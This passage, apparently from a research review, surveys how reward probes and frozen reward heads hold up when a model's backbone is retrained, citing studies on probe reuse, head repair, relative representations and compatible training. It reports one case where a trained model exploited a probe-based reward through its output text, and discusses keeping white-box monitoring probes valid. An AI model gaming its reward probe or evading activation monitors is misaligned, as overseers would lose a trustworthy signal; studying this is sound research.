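After training, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes on the trained policy's own activations to choose the best of 32 corrections. The success rates were essentially the same as with the original model's activations. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for using a frozen readout on a policy's backbone. However, it comes from one training run and compares success rates, not individual scores. The probes also used attention over many tokens and, unlike a reward head, were never trained together with the backbone. Most importantly, training never rewarded the policy for changing the activations the probes read.

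Wolf and colleagues used the same design to train a model to write problems of suitable difficulty for another model. The trained model could still exploit the probe through the text it wrote, and with a single fixed probe, its problems collapsed onto one topic. Taking the lowest score from several probes reduced the collapse, and the share of suitably difficult problems was still 86% higher than the untrained model's.

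If the scores must come from the changing backbone, the head can be retrained along with it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compared frozen probes with probes trained for a few more steps after each model update and probes refitted from scratch. Refitting is meant to keep the reward informative, but it also changes the reward during training.

A developer can also change the head deliberately while keeping the old backbone. In pairs the reward model had ranked incorrectly, Liu and colleagues found directions in the representation that separated flawed responses from good ones. They removed the head's component along those directions, which raised the share of correct rankings in the targeted categories by an average of 21.1 percentage points without any gradient training. The directions are specific to one backbone, so the developer would have to find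 them again after an update.

A head built on relative representations, which describe a text by its angles to anchor texts, may need fewer repairs. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* found that one refusal fine-tuning update with 256 examples lowered the AUC of standard probes on Qwen2.5-7B by 8.1 points. Probes that used relative representations lost 0.1 to 1.2 points on average across the updates tested, though they only had to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

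Compatible training comes from image retrieval, where a company may have stored millions of vectors from an old model and wants a new model's vectors to work with them. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) explains that the original method keeps the old classifier fixed as a reference while the new network trains, which is close to training a new backbone under a frozen reward head. In *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026), networks trained without such a constraint failed the compatibility test on both image datasets, while every method that used a constraint passed, even with a new architecture. However, compatible networks often perform worse than ones trained independently.

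For a reward model, the equivalent would be to penalise changes in the old scores on stored responses while the backbone learns its new task. This would preserve the head's scores only on texts like the stored ones, so the checks would still be necessary.

*You CAN Teach an Old Model New Tricks* (2026) avoids the trade-off in retrieval by keeping the old vector unchanged and adding new coordinates from a LoRA branch. A frozen head that used only the old coordinates would give the same scores as before, but the old computation would still have to run for every response.
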